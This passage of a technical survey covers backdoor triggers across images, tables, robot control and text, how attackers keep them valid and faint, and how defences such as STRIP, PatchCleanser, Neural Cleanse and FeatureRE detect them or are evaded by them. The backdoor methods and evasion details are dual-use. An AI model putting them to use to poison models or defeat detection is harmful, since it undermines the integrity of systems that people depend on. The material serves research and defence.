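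Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so natural images vary little in the direction of a fine checkerboard. The checkerboard's success as a trigger therefore fits the theory that triggers work best in directions where the data vary little. But a pattern calculated from the images' measured variation, with red, green and blue free to differ, succeeded only 10.23% of the time. Requiring the same change in all three colours raised success to 93.48%. Low variance is not enough on its own, because the network also has to learn the pattern from a few examples.

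## What counts as a valid trigger outside images?

An attacker can keep an image valid by clipping every pixel to its limits. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) points out that tables are harder to keep valid because they mix continuous numbers, whole numbers and categories, each with its own range. A record can also stay within all of these ranges and still describe something impossible, as can a robot's sensor readings. Similarly, a sentence made entirely of real words can be nonsense.

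### An impossible record with valid fields

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to predict which customers will accept an offer. An attacker wants to activate a first-layer neuron with a trigger that covers four fields. The weights and limits below are invented.

| Field | Permitted values | Weight | One-line formula | Best consistent record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 18 to 95 | −0.02 per year | 18 | 60 |
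| Years as a customer | 0 to 60 | 0.05 per year | 60 | 60 |
| Earlier marketing calls | 0 to 20 | −0.1 per call | 0 | 1 |
| Result of those calls | Success, failure or none | 0.5 for success, otherwise 0 | Success | Success |
| Weighted sum | | | 3.14 | 2.20 |

Each value in the formula's record is in range, but together they describe an 18-year-old who has been a customer for 60 years and bought something after marketing calls that nobody made.

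The last column adds two rules: nobody can be a customer for longer than they have been alive, and a success requires at least one call. The best age then jumps from 18 to 60. Each extra year of age subtracts 0.02 but allows another year as a customer, which adds 0.05.

The search has to take the rules into account from the start, because repairing the formula's record afterwards works much worse. If the attacker keeps the age at 18, lowers the years as a customer to 18 and adds one call, the weighted sum is only 0.94.

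Even the best consistent record describes someone who has been a customer since birth. The record is well-formed but probably out of distribution, because few real records look like it.

A trigger in a table usually sets only some of the fields, and its values must be consistent with the rest of the record. For example, setting "years as a customer" to 40 is fine for a 60-year-old but impossible for a 25-year-old. The attacker therefore has to check the trigger against each record that will carry it. This check isn't needed for images, where a trigger with pixel values in range is valid whatever the rest of the picture shows.

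### Rules for one field and rules between fields

*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) studies how an attacker can alter a record so that a model that has not been tampered with misclassifies it. It separates structure constraints, which apply to one feature or its encoding, from relation constraints, which connect different features. In its example, a phishing detector describes a web page with a list of numbers. A value of 0.5 for a yes-or-no feature breaks a structure constraint. A page on which 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites breaks a relation constraint, although each percentage is in range on its own.

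*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) also lists mutability, meaning whether an attacker can change a feature. For instance, a loan applicant might misstate their income but can't alter the lender's record of past repayments.

Structure constraints usually follow from how developers defined the features. Relation constraints are harder to obtain because often nobody has written them down. For a set of 45,000 bank-marketing records, Ben-Tov and colleagues used four rules that two of them, Deutch and Frost, had identified in earlier work. Under one rule, the outcome of the previous campaign is "unknown" if the bank did not contact the customer during it. Under another, students are single and no older than 35, which holds for 99.8% of the records. A married student of 40 is unusual but possible, so such a rule measures plausibility more than validity.

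Ben-Tov and colleagues also used a program that finds such rules in the training data. A set of 5,000 rules accepted 88.3% of genuine test records and rejected 75.1% of records altered to break one of the four known rules. A set of 3.5 million rules rejected every altered record but accepted only 14.4% of the genuine ones. Rules found this way may therefore accept impossible records and reject real ones.

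The researchers then tried to rebuild 11 real phishing pages to match the altered numbers. At most about 55% of the pages evaded the detector. Adding the automatically found rules gave no improvement over changing as few features as possible, probably because each extra change could contradict something else in the record.

### Triggers beyond the range of a table

Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, tested backdoors in three transformers designed for tables: TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer. Their attacker can see the training data and poison a small share of it, but does not know the model. They used a synthetic dataset and four real benchmarks:

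| Dataset | Records | Numerical fields | Categorical fields | Classes | Accuracy without a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CovType (types of forest) | 581,000 | 10 | 44 | 7 | 94–96% |
| HIGGS (particle collisions) | 11 million | 28 | 0 | 2 | 77–79% |
| LOAN (loans) | 589,000 | 60 | 8 | 2 | 66–67% |
| SDSS (objects in the sky) | 100,000 | 41 | 0 | 3 | 98–99% |

The out-of-bounds trigger sets a field to its maximum plus 10% of its range. If ages in the data run from 18 to 95, the trigger is an age of 102.7. No clean record has this value, so the value alone can distinguish the poisoned records.

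One such field was usually enough. With 3% of the training data poisoned, even the least effective field gave a success rate close to 100% in all but one case, and clean accuracy hardly changed. Much lower poisoning rates were often enough, although the rate needed could differ at least twentyfold between fields. Using two or three fields helped a little at very low rates, but the benefit faded above about 0.5%. SAINT was the main exception, because a single field did not reliably take the attack's success rate above 99% on CovType, even at 1% poisoning.

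Fields with evenly spread values tended to make weaker triggers than fields with a tall, narrow peak. This fits the theory that triggers work best where the data vary little. The way the trigger is defined probably contributes too, because a value 10% beyond the range is only about 2.1 standard deviations from the average in an evenly spread field, but more than 5 in a field of 100,000 values that follow a bell curve.

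Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, used a trigger much further out of range, setting several fields to 10 standard deviations above their average. They tested it on TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, models that read labelled example records along with each new record and need no retraining for a new task. The researchers put the trigger in 10 of 2,000 examples and labelled those examples harmless. On one dataset of network traffic, the two models then classified 95.9% and 99.7% of malicious records containing the trigger as harmless.

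These results show that the models easily learn an extreme trigger value, but real traffic may be unable to produce one. For a percentage with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 30, the trigger value would be 350%. Nassiri and colleagues describe their trigger as deliberately out-of-distribution.

### Triggers made from common values

Pleiter and colleagues also designed an in-bounds trigger, which sets the three fields that matter most for classification to their most common values in the dataset. They chose the fields by averaging importance over five models trained on clean data, and checked that no clean record contained all three values.

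This trigger needed more poisoning, up to 3% of the training data. At that rate, its success was close to 100% in most cases, but for SAINT on SDSS it averaged 90% over five runs and reached 96% at best. The researchers suspect that SAINT's high capacity and the small dataset caused the lower rate, perhaps together with the number of classes.

They argue that the in-bounds trigger is harder to learn because no single value should activate the backdoor on its own. Suppose 30% of 100,000 records have a certain value, and the attacker writes it into 3,000 records as part of a three-value trigger. Only about 9% of the records with that value are then poisoned, so the value alone only weakly predicts the attacker's label. If the three values never occur together in clean data, the full combination identifies the poisoned records perfectly, but the model has to learn it.

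The researchers' tests of other in-range values suggest that an attacker loses little by avoiding impossible values. When they set the three fields to their lowest values, success was close to 100% with at most 0.4% poisoning, except for SAINT on SDSS. Using common values therefore seems to account for most of the extra poisoning.

On HIGGS, the three most common values made even a clean model predict the target class for most records, so a high success rate there is weak evidence that the backdoor works.

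Common values can also fail as triggers. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) compared the in-bounds trigger with random in-range values in about 8% of the fields and with its own optimised trigger, with 2% of the training data poisoned. XGBoost, the last model in the table, is a widely used program based on decision trees.

| Dataset | Trigger | FT-Transformer | SAINT | TabNet | XGBoost |
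|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census (32,561 records) | Most common values | 15.2% | 17.5% | 2.0% | 18.6% |
| | Random in-range values | 86.8% | 87.8% | 53.0% | 100.0% |
| | Optimised | 99.6% | 93.4% | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| Bank marketing (11,162 records) | Most common values | 28.8% | 78.1% | 24.2% | 99.3% |
| | Random in-range values | 96.0% | 95.9% | 73.0% | 99.7% |
| | Optimised | 99.9% | 100.0% | 88.2% | 97.3% |

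On three larger datasets, all three triggers succeeded at least 93% of the time. One likely reason for the lower success on the small datasets is that they contain few poisoned examples to learn from, only about 520 for the census data. Another likely reason is that common values often occur together. Most people in the census data have neither capital gains nor capital losses, and many work 40 hours a week, so a trigger made from these three values would appear in a large share of clean records, whose correct labels would contradict the attacker's.

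### How CatBack treats categories

Pleiter and colleagues' triggers change only numerical fields. A gradient search can't change a category such as "divorced" by a small amount, and changing the usual one-hot inputs separately can select two categories at once. CatBack gives each category a single number based on how often it occurs:

(largest count − category's count) / (largest count − 1)

Tajalli and colleagues illustrate this with four categories, A, B, C and D, that occur 50, 50, 30 and 20 times. A and B would both get 0, so the method moves B to 0.01 to keep them apart. C gets 0.41 and D gets 0.61.

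The trigger is a list of amounts to add to the fields, and the search adjusts these amounts to make a model trained on clean data predict the target class. A penalty keeps the altered records close to the most common values. Clipping keeps each field in range, and rounding turns the result into the nearest real category. If the trigger adds 0.3 in this example, A and B become C. C rises to 0.71, which clipping reduces to 0.61, so it becomes D. D stays the same because it is already at the upper limit.

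Every altered field therefore contains a real category, but the numbers reflect only frequency, so two unrelated categories can be neighbours because they are equally common. Clipping and rounding also treat each field separately, so in the census data they would not prevent a trigger from changing "husband" to "wife" while leaving the person's sex as male.

Tajalli and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no accepted measure of how noticeable a change to a table is. They suggest that a good measure would cover relationships between fields as well as the change to each field. Those relationships differ between datasets, and identifying them may take a specialist. In medical records, for example, a doctor may have to judge which combinations of age and test result are believable.

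With 1% poisoning, CatBack succeeded more than 90% of the time in most tests. A trigger calculated with TabNet also worked on XGBoost, whose decision trees provide no gradients. With 2% poisoning, CatBack succeeded 97% to 100% of the time on models trained by Google's AutoML service across five datasets. The trigger search already pushes a clean model towards the target class, so some of this success does not depend on a backdoor.

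### Sensor readings in control tasks

*TrojanTO* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) puts backdoors in models that control simulated robots. Each model takes a sequence of recent states and actions, plus the total reward it should aim for, and outputs the next action. For two of the robots, a running "half-cheetah" and a two-legged walker, each state contains 17 numbers and each action contains six. The attacker edits an already trained model using ten recorded runs, which on average make up 0.3% of the runs in a dataset.

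In one experiment, the researchers compared five sources of trigger values, always at the same three positions in the state. An attack counted as a success only if all six numbers in the action came close enough to the target.

| Source of the trigger values | Largest value (half-cheetah, walker) | Success, half-cheetah | Success, walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 8.5, 9.8 | 0.557 | 0.367 |
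| Chosen by hand | 4.4, 4.1 | 0.000 | 0.617 |
| Taken from recorded states | 2.0, 2.6 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Copied from an earlier attack | 4.6, 2.0 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Beyond the normal bounds | 100, 100 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

(The second column ignores minus signs.)

Values taken from recorded states scored zero, as did the out-of-range values in the bottom row, and the most successful trigger for the walker was one the researchers chose by hand. The bottom row therefore doesn't establish that out-of-range triggers fail because they are invalid. Dai and colleagues give no specific reason why the values of 100 failed. One possible explanation is that very large inputs can make training unstable.

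The training method also matters. In another experiment with the same positions and target action, a different attack used preset trigger values and poisoned 10% of the recorded runs. Its success rates were 0.507 and 0.413, so values that don't come from a gradient search can work under other conditions. The target action was also difficult, with the six numbers rising from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. When the target was 1 for every number, the success rates were 1.000 and 0.993.

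The choice of positions mattered even more than the source of the values. With learned values, success was 0.915 and 0.880 at positions 1, 2 and 3, but 0.000 and 0.013 at positions 1, 10 and 14. Changing all 17 numbers gave zero success on both robots. The researchers found no way to predict good positions from the model's gradients.

A valid trigger in a control task has to agree with the other readings and with what happened a moment earlier, because limits on each reading don't guarantee a physically possible state. Suppose a robot's angle readings show that a joint turned 0.02 radians in 0.05 seconds, an average speed of 0.4 radians per second. A speed reading of 6.8 radians per second might be within the sensor's limits, but it is hard to reconcile with the angle readings.

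### Words and tokens

A language model or text classifier takes tokens as input, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A gradient shows how to change an embedding to help the attacker, but usually no token has exactly the resulting numbers. As *Patronus* (2025) explains, gradients therefore can't update the words directly, and the search has to choose replacements from the vocabulary.

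Suppose the gradient of the attacker's score is (1, −2) and the current token has the embedding (0, 0). Replacing it with a token at (1, 0) should raise the score by about 1, and replacing it with a token at (0, −1) should raise it by about 2, so the search would try the second token first. These are only estimates, because the gradient describes small changes and replacing a token can be a large change. Testing every possibility is rarely practical, since a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 27 trillion three-token sequences.

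Any sequence of tokens is within a text model's input range, but many are not readable text. *Patronus* gives the example of "pulchritude", which one vocabulary splits into "pu", "lch", "rit" and "ude", most of which mean nothing on their own.

Fluency is another requirement, and researchers often measure it by perplexity. *ConfGuard* (2025) defines the perplexity of m tokens as P^(−1/m), where P is the probability that a language model assigns to the whole sequence. If four tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, each given the tokens before it, the perplexity is about 2.8. If an unexpected token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 replaces the last one, the perplexity rises to 20.

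An attacker can penalise high perplexity when searching for a trigger. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) describes a test of this on a sentiment classifier without a backdoor. Adding the words "fearlessly captivating vulnerability" lowered the classifier's accuracy from 89.3% to 12.1%. The phrase is grammatical, but a person would probably find it odd.

Backdoor attackers also have a reason to avoid very natural wording. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) notes that triggers made of rare words reduce clean accuracy less. An unusual combination of ordinary words may be a compromise, like a rare combination of common values in a table.

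The table below compares the limits on triggers in each domain.

| Domain | Allowed set | Usual optimisation | Typical sign of invalidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Any pixel values within their limits | One-line formula for a first-layer neuron, otherwise gradient search with clipping | A pixel value outside the limits |
| Tables | A range or list of categories for each field, plus rules between fields | Common or extreme values, or gradient search followed by rounding | Two categories at once, or fields that contradict each other |
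| Control tasks | Readings that are within physical limits and consistent over time | Gradient search within set bounds | A reading that doesn't fit the others or the previous state |
| Text | Sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary | Choice among tokens, guided by gradients | Meaningless word fragments or a sudden rise in perplexity |

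## Does a valid trigger escape notice when the input is checked?

A trigger made of valid values will always pass a range check, which compares each value with its limits, but it may fail other checks. An ordinary image file always passes a range check because it can't store a value outside 0 to 255. Defenders can also test for statistical outliers, show the input to a person, or alter the input and see whether the model's prediction changes. A small block of pure black and white pixels is valid, but any of these three checks may reveal it.

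### Tests for statistical outliers

The simplest outlier test compares each pixel with the values it normally takes. It would catch a white pixel in the dark corner of a handwritten digit image, but it is almost useless on photographs. If a pixel's values are spread evenly from 0 to 255, their standard deviation is about 74, so pure black and pure white are only 1.7 standard deviations from the average. A test that flags values more than three standard deviations away would never catch them.

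Checking combinations of pixels reveals more. In the best trigger for the 3 by 3 filter, 7 of the 12 pairs of neighbouring pixels jump between black and white, far more than in most parts of a photograph. Printed text and sharp edges also contain such jumps, so a test strict enough to catch the trigger would reject some genuine pictures. Tables have the same problem, and automatically found rules rejected most genuine records.

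Other tests examine the model's internal features. Beatrix, one of the detectors that Feng and colleagues list, checks correlations between these features. Beatrix and two other detectors performed near chance against the family of varied, faint triggers in *Lilith* (2026). But faint triggers don't always blend in better in the model's features. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, tracked how much information a model's last hidden layer carried about its inputs and predictions during training. By this measure, the conspicuous patches of Gu and colleagues blended in better than many invisible triggers.

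### What invisibility costs

For the 3 by 3 filter, whose absolute weights add up to 3.7, replacing a mid-grey square with the best in-range trigger raises the neuron's input by 1.85. An attacker who wants a faint trigger might allow a change of at most 8 steps per pixel, as Gao and colleagues did. The most this can add is

8/255 × 3.7 = 0.116

which is about a sixteenth as much.

Ordinary differences between images easily hide such a small gain. If pixel values were random, the neuron's input would vary with a standard deviation of 0.42. If an attacker set the bias so that a mid-grey square with the faint trigger produced an activation of 0.1, nearly half of all random squares would also activate the neuron.

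Spreading the trigger over more pixels strengthens its effect relative to random variation. If all the weights have the same absolute value, the trigger's contribution grows in proportion to the number of pixels, but the random variation grows only with the square root of that number. With a change of 8 steps per pixel, the contribution is about a third of a standard deviation for 9 pixels and three standard deviations for the 784 pixels of a digit image. Real pixels are not independent, so the actual advantage depends on the pattern.

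### Hiding, spreading and blending a trigger

Li, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, tried two ways of making triggers invisible. One was steganography, which hides a message inside other data. They stored the word "Apple", repeated 100 times, in the lowest bits of the pixel values, where changing one bit alters a value by a single step.

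The text has 500 characters, or 4,000 bits, and a 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values. The text therefore fills the lowest bit of every value and the second-lowest bit of 928 of them, so no value changes by more than 3 steps. On German traffic signs, this trigger succeeded 92.6% to 98.9% of the time for three pairs of classes.

Shorter messages are harder to see but harder to learn. In a test on CIFAR-10, the model needed 300 passes through the training data to learn a 200-character trigger and 11 to learn a 600-character one. The hidden bits also disturb the natural pattern of low bits in an image, which Li and colleagues acknowledge software can detect. JPEG compression would probably destroy the message.

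Their second method searches for a trigger that activates a neuron in the second-to-last layer, while penalising the trigger's size (regularisation). They tried three definitions of size and compared the results with a visible trigger like those Liu, Ma and colleagues designed in 2018. In the table, overall size is the square root of the sum of squared changes.

| Trigger | Overall size | Activation before search | Activation after search | Attack success rate |
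|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible trigger | 23.7 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 100% |
| Penalty on total squared change | 20.0 | 1.09 | 3.49 | 96.4% |
| Penalty on number of changed pixels | 24.0 | 0.30 | 1.09 | 99.8% |
| Penalty on largest change | 6.1 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 99.5% |

The trigger with the highest activation had the lowest success rate, and the one with the lowest activation succeeded 99.5% of the time while being about a quarter the size of the visible trigger. The attacker retrains the model after finding the trigger, so a weak response can be enough if it differs clearly from the response to clean images.

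The size needed also depends on the data. With the penalty on total squared change, success exceeded 90% at every size tested on CIFAR-10, but on traffic signs it exceeded 80% only when the size was above 9.

Eggen and colleagues used smoothing, which removes the abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels, but a smooth pattern can't match weights whose signs alternate from pixel to pixel.

Blending brings the trigger's colour closer to its surroundings. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) mixes a fixed grey with the average colour of the area the trigger covers, then adds a faint texture that is the same in every image, which gives the model a consistent pattern to learn. If the fixed grey is 128 and the area averages 220, an equal mixture gives 174, which halves the contrast from 92 steps to 46.

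A trigger's colour also affects how noticeable it is. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that strengthening the trigger in the blue channel raised the attack's success rate and was less visible than strengthening it by the same amount in other channels. It also found that black-and-white triggers were harder to conceal.

### Measuring what people can see

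Researchers usually estimate visibility with formulas. The most common is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which *3S-Attack* (2025) defines for a clean image and its triggered copy as

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(MAX²/MSE)

MAX is the highest pixel value and MSE is the average squared change. PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher PSNR means a fainter trigger. Changing every pixel value by 8 steps gives an MSE of 64 and a PSNR of 30.1 dB.

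Two other measures are meant to imitate human vision. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS compares the features that a trained network extracts from the two images, and equals 0 for identical images.

*IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses all three measures to evaluate an attack on ImageNet that has a separate trigger for each of the 1,000 classes. It sets a minimum PSNR during the search and compares the results with Univ, an earlier attack with visible triggers. The third column converts the PSNR into a typical (root-mean-square) change.

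| Trigger | PSNR (dB) | Typical change (steps) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Univ | 19.3 | 28 | 0.824 | 0.297 |
| IU, minimum 26 dB | 26.4 | 12 | 0.694 | 0.414 |
| IU, minimum 28 dB | 28.7 | 9 | 0.785 | 0.319 |
| IU, minimum 30 dB | 30.0 | 8 | 0.895 | 0.280 |
| IU, minimum 32 dB | 32.4 | 6 | 0.897 | 0.235 |
| IU, minimum 34 dB | 34.1 | 5 | 0.906 | 0.191 |

The measures disagree about the two strongest IU triggers. Their PSNR is much better than Univ's, but their SSIM and LPIPS are worse.

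Faint triggers can still be effective. With two poisoned images per class, IU succeeded 72.0% of the time and Univ only 0.4%. With eleven per class, both succeeded about 94% of the time. However, IU's success rates fell when its triggers were made less visible by raising the minimum PSNR to 32 or 34 dB.

All these measures can mislead for small patches because they average over the whole image. A 4 by 4 block of black and white pixels on a mid-grey image of 224 by 224 pixels has a PSNR of 41 dB, which is better than every trigger in the table, but anyone looking closely could see it.

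Researchers also disagree about the LPIPS value at which a trigger becomes visible. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes values below 0.29 as "well within the imperceptibility threshold", while Lin and colleagues call Univ's triggers "visibly intrusive" at 0.297. LPIPS values also depend on the network that extracts the features, so a cut-off from one study may not suit another.

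Two studies tested more directly whether people notice triggers that are valid inputs. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 people tried to pick the image with a trigger from groups of five. They did no better than chance, even though the researchers had told them what triggers typically look like. For text, *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) had 34 students choose the suspicious sample from five. They found one trigger sentence 97.1% of the time because it didn't fit the surrounding text, but they spotted triggers based on a topic less often than chance.

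### Altering the input and watching the prediction

Some defences detect a trigger by its strong effect on the model's predictions. STRIP blends the incoming image with several clean ones. The prediction for an ordinary image usually changes from blend to blend, so a prediction that stays the same suggests a trigger.

STRIP works best on strong patches. In *When the World Lies* (2026), which tests backdoors in models used for control, it separated patch-triggered inputs from clean ones perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. The AUC is the probability that a random triggered input is rated more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For a faint pattern added to the input, the AUC fell to 0.72, because STRIP's blending washed the trigger out. Li and colleagues had predicted this weakness in 2019.

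*IDEA* (2026) found a similar gap for AI agents that operate a computer through its screen. STRIP flagged 93.7% of inputs with a patch trigger, with a false-alarm rate of about 1% in that test, but at most 16.9% of inputs with any other kind of trigger. A vision-language model acting as a judge flagged 48.1% of triggers disguised as pop-ups and at most 2.8% of the others.

STRIP's AUC against IU was between 0.31 and 0.42, which means that it tended to rate triggered images as less suspicious than clean ones. Lin and colleagues treat such low values as a failure of detection, but reversing the rule would raise an AUC of 0.31 to 0.69. A defender would have to know in advance to reverse it.

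SCALE-UP, another defence of this type, multiplies all the pixel values and checks whether the prediction stays the same. *TED++* (2025) points out that the valid range limits this method, because clipping can alter the trigger. If a trigger contains greys of 100 and 200, tripling and then clipping them turns both into 255 and erases the difference.

Cao and colleagues did not test STRIP or SCALE-UP on their switch neuron, but its formula suggests that STRIP would probably miss the trigger and SCALE-UP would detect it. STRIP blends the input with other images. In an equal blend of the 3 by 3 trigger and a mid-grey square, the weighted distance from the trigger is about 0.93, so with λ = 0.1 the neuron outputs zero. SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values, which leaves black at 0, and clipping returns white to 255. The trigger is therefore unchanged while the rest of the picture washes out, so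 the prediction should stay stable, which SCALE-UP treats as a sign of a backdoor.

### Covering parts of the image

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes a defence that tries to recover the correct label by covering the patch. The defence is designed for adversarial patches, which fool models that nobody has tampered with. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still calls it the state of the art for single-label image classifiers among defences with a proven guarantee against patches.

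The defence covers the image with one square mask at a time, by default in 36 overlapping positions. If the model gives the same label every time, the defence accepts that label. Suppose a picture of a dog has a trigger for "cat" in one corner. The model outputs "dog" when the mask over that corner hides the trigger, but "cat" for the other 35 masks, which leave the trigger visible.

A majority vote would give "cat", so the defence checks each minority label with a second round of masks. It keeps the mask that led to "dog" in place and adds each of the 36 masks in turn. The first mask already hides the trigger, so the model should predict "dog" every time, and the defence then returns that label.

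The second round also guards against accidental minority labels. Suppose another mask hid part of the dog and the model output "fox" with the trigger still visible. One of the second masks would then hide the trigger, and the model would output "dog". Since the two outputs differ, the defence rejects "fox".

Xiang and colleagues prove that the final label is correct, whatever the patch looks like, under two conditions:

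- At least one mask covers the whole patch.
- The model labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks.

The proof makes no assumption about the model's training, so it also applies to backdoored models. The second condition holds for only some images. With a vision transformer on ImageNet, the defence guaranteed the correct label for 66.4% of test images against a patch covering 1% of the image, 62.1% at 2% and 59.0% at 3%. Accuracy on clean images was about 84%, within about a percentage point of the undefended model's.

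The defender must choose in advance the largest patch size to guard against. The basic certificate also assumes a single square patch. To cover two patches, the defence must use pairs of masks in each round, and the model must label the clean image correctly under any four masks. On 500 ImageNet images, the guarantee covered 45.8% of images for two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% for one patch of 2%. There is no guarantee against a faint trigger spread over the whole image, because a mask that covered the trigger would also cover the picture.

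### PatchCleanser against the switch neuron

Cao and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on their ImageNet backdoor. For small triggers, it reduced the attack success rate to the level of random guessing, about 0.1% with 1,000 classes. For triggers of 31 by 31 pixels (about 1.9% of a 224 by 224 image) or more, the success rate was 100%. An attack they adapted to PatchCleanser also succeeded 100% of the time.

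Cao and colleagues' result for large triggers depends on how they set up the defence. They used 1% of the pixels as "the patch for PatchCleanser", which could mean the expected trigger or the mask. In Xiang and colleagues' standard set-up, guarding against a 1% patch (about 23 by 23 pixels) requires masks of 56 by 56. A mask that size would cover all of a 31 by 31 trigger in the bottom right corner, where Cao and colleagues put their triggers by default. A 100% success rate is easier to explain if the masks covered only 1% of the image, or about 22 by 22 pixels.

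A defender can guard against larger triggers by enlarging the masks. With 36 masks, a size of 63 by 63 is enough to cover a 31 by 31 trigger anywhere in the image. This trigger falls within the 2% setting, where the guarantee holds for 62.1% of images instead of 66.4%.

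## Can a defender find or remove the backdoor by examining the model?

A defender who has the model but has never seen a triggered input can search for the trigger using trigger inversion, which is the same optimisation the attacker runs. The defender keeps the weights fixed and looks for a small pattern that makes the model assign ordinary images to one class. Because an attacker can only send in-range inputs, the defender only has to search in-range patterns.

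### The search in Neural Cleanse

In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, described the method on which most later trigger inversion builds. For each class t, the defender stamps a candidate trigger on clean images and minimises

L(f(x′), t) + ρ Σ m

Here x′ = x(1 − m) + δm, as for the attacker, and the loss L is small when the model f assigns x′ to class t. The sum of the mask values measures the trigger's size, and ρ sets how heavily the search penalises size. Mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because a gradient search can't switch a pixel on or off in small steps. For example, a mask value of 0.3 and a trigger value of 0 turn a pixel of 200 into 140. The result is always valid, as with a transparent trigger.

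Without the size penalty, the search could cover every image with a complete picture of the target class, which would fool any classifier. The penalty makes it look for the smallest pattern that still moves more than 99% of the images into the target class. In a clean model, this pattern is fairly large for every class. A backdoor provides a shortcut to one class, so the pattern for that class should be much smaller than the others.

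An outlier test then compares the sizes. Suppose a model has seven classes and the searches find patterns of size 12, 60, 68, 70, 75, 80 and 90. The median is 70. The distances from it are 58, 10, 2, 0, 5, 10 and 20, and their median is 10. The anomaly index of a class is its distance divided by 1.4826 times this median distance, which makes it comparable to a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The smallest pattern has an index of 58/14.8 = 3.9. The defender treats its class as the target of a backdoor because the pattern is smaller than the median and its index is above the cut-off of 2.

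Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They made four by data poisoning, with a white square as the trigger. The other two were face-recognition models that Liu, Ma and colleagues had built with their neuron search in 2018. The anomaly index was above 3 for all six and below 2 for their clean versions.

| Model | Size of attacker's trigger (pixels) | Size of recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|
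| Digits, poisoned | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs, poisoned | 16 | 14.7 |
| YouTube faces, poisoned | 25 | 22.8 |
| Public figures' faces, poisoned | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces, neuron search, square | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces, neuron search, watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the poisoned models, the recovered trigger was in the same place as the original and looked roughly like it. In the last two models, it was elsewhere in the image and much smaller. All the recovered triggers worked more than 97.5% of the time, so a defender can detect a backdoor without finding the attacker's pattern.

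The outlier test identifies the target class less precisely when a model has many classes. In the YouTube model, which has 1,283, it also flagged 23 classes that had no backdoor. In a normal distribution, about 29 would fall below the cut-off by chance, although the clean version of the model had none. Searching every class took 5.2 hours, and dropping unpromising classes early cut this to 1.3 hours.

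### A neuron with no slope to follow

A gradient search works only if small changes to the candidate trigger change the model's output. The search found a working trigger for the six models above, so a partly correct trigger must have had some effect on their output.

The switch neuron designed by Cao and colleagues gives the search no such hints. It outputs zero unless the input's weighted distance from the trigger is less than λ. In the 3 by 3 example with λ = 0.1, a mid-grey square gives the neuron a total of −1.75. Brightening a pixel of weight 0.6 by 0.1 raises the total to −1.69, but the output is still zero. Every slope through this neuron is therefore zero, so the search follows only the slopes of the rest of the network and finds the same patterns it would find without the backdoor path.

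The search could still succeed if the other slopes happened to push the pixels to within λ of the trigger, but nothing guides the pixels there.

### Searching over features and activations

Looking for a fixed patch also works poorly on triggers that alter the whole picture, such as a slight warp or a change of style. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) introduced FeatureRE, which searches the model's internal features instead. It looks for a small set of features, by default at most 5% of those in the last convolutional layer. Setting these features to the right values should make the model predict the target class for any image.

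Searching over internal features is difficult because they have no obvious valid range. A pixel must lie between 0 and 255, but the input format doesn't directly limit activations deep in the network, so an unrestricted search could choose values that no image produces. FeatureRE therefore trains a second network to make small changes to real images, and takes the feature values from those altered images.

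With ten clean images per class, FeatureRE classified 93% of models correctly as clean or backdoored, averaged over six combinations of dataset and attack. This was 17 to 35 percentage points better than four earlier inversion methods. Wang, Mei and colleagues also removed the backdoors they found by reversing the sign of the selected features. In five tests, this lowered the average attack success rate from 96.76% to 0.26% with almost no loss of accuracy on clean inputs. An attack adapted to FeatureRE reduced its detection accuracy to 65%.

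*No Trust Issues Here* (Nafisi, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster search, built for a contest hosted by Sharif University of Technology. Entrants had one minute per model and 1% of the training data. For each class, the method passes 30 clean images through the first block of the network, then adjusts the activations for 100 steps to make the model as confident as possible in that class. It flags the model if the highest confidence score is far above the others. It classified 78% of models correctly, one percentage point behind the best entry, while the method it extends reached about 60%.

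The rule for "far above" fits an exponential distribution to all the scores except the highest, and flags the model if the probability of a score at least that high is below 0.08. If the scores of a clean ten-class model followed such a distribution, the model would be wrongly flagged more than half the time (1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57%). The 0.08 is therefore better understood as a tuned threshold than as a false-alarm rate.

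A defender could in principle get around a silent switch neuron by searching over activations, because this sets the neuron's output directly, without needing an input that produces it. Success would depend on where the search starts. The next neuron in Cao and colleagues' path has a bias of zero, so when the switch outputs zero, this neuron's total is exactly zero, where standard software treats the slope of a ReLU as zero. A search that started from the activations of clean images would therefore get stuck, but one that started from small positive random values would have a steep slope to follow. This follows from the formulas, but an experiment would have to confirm it.

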